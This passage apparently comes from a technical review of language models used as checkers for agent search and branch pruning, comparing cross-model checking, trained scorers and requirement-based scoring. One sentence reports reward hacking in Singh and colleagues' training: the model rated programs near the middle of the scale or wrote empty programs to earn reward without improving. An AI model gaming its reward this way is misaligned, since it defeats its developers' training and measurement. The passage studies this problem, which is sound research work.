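where p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer, and E is the average over questions. Suppose there are four models and s is 0.5. If p is 0.4 on every question, the chance is 0.8%. If p is 0.8 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, average accuracy is still 40%, but the chance rises to 3.1%. Liu measured 0% on AIME and 3.0% on GPQA.

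Using a different model as the checker doesn't always help. When LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check GPT-4.1's programs, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own. They ran only three trials with Claude, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

A trained scorer is another option, but it may not work well on unfamiliar questions. Liu's panel was about as good as the best of four trained scorers on mathematics, the subject they were trained for, and better than all of them on GPQA.

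Singh and colleagues instead trained one model both to write programs and to compare them. It reached 53.9% on one benchmark, while a version trained to score each program on its own reached 47.4%. They had to prevent the model from earning reward without improving, either by rating every program near the middle of the scale to avoid large errors or by writing empty programs that were easy to identify as wrong.

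### From finished answers to unfinished branches

Nearly all these tests involve choosing among finished answers. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes one baseline in which a model chooses the best of three complete attempts, and another in which it chooses the best of three possible next steps and the agent continues from there. The second is closer to pruning, because a mistake changes everything that follows.

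A beam search could use FineVerify's list of requirements to credit branches for partial progress. In the album example, a branch that has found Stanton Moore has settled one of three steps. But "not found" would be ambiguous for an unfinished branch. It could mean that a search found no support, as it does for a finished answer, or that the branch hasn't searched for that fact yet. Scoring both cases as 0 would penalize a branch for steps it hasn't reached.

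Equal weights would also be a problem, because a branch that has confirmed two minor details would outrank one that has found only the fact on which every later step depends. With three requirements, only four scores are possible, so ties would remain common. The search would also need more calls. A one-round ALLIES search makes 19, six of them for scoring. Replacing each scoring call with three checks, at one call per check, and adding one call to split the question would raise the total to 32, not counting any additional searches.

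Averaging wouldn't correct a prompt that rates the current answer instead of the branch's prospects. Kwok and colleagues also scored partly completed attempts and found that scores usually rose with each step, even in attempts that failed. The average rank correlation between score and step number was 0.85 for successes and 0.77 for failures. Like the rise in confidence from added text, this would probably affect decisions about when to stop more than decisions about which branches to prune.

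Agreement between models is harder to adapt because it can't be measured on a branch without a real answer. Side-by-side comparison doesn't need a final answer, but it would need a prompt about which branch is more likely to succeed.

One experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to pruning. The model repeatedly merged groups of four solutions to mathematics problems into new ones, and after every two rounds the program kept only the best 8 of 16. When the model chose these by comparing solutions with each other, accuracy reached 93.3%, in less time than merging without selection took to reach similar accuracy. When it chose them by scoring each solution separately, progress was slower than with no selection. However, every candidate was a complete solution, so the experiment didn't test the scoring of unfinished branches.
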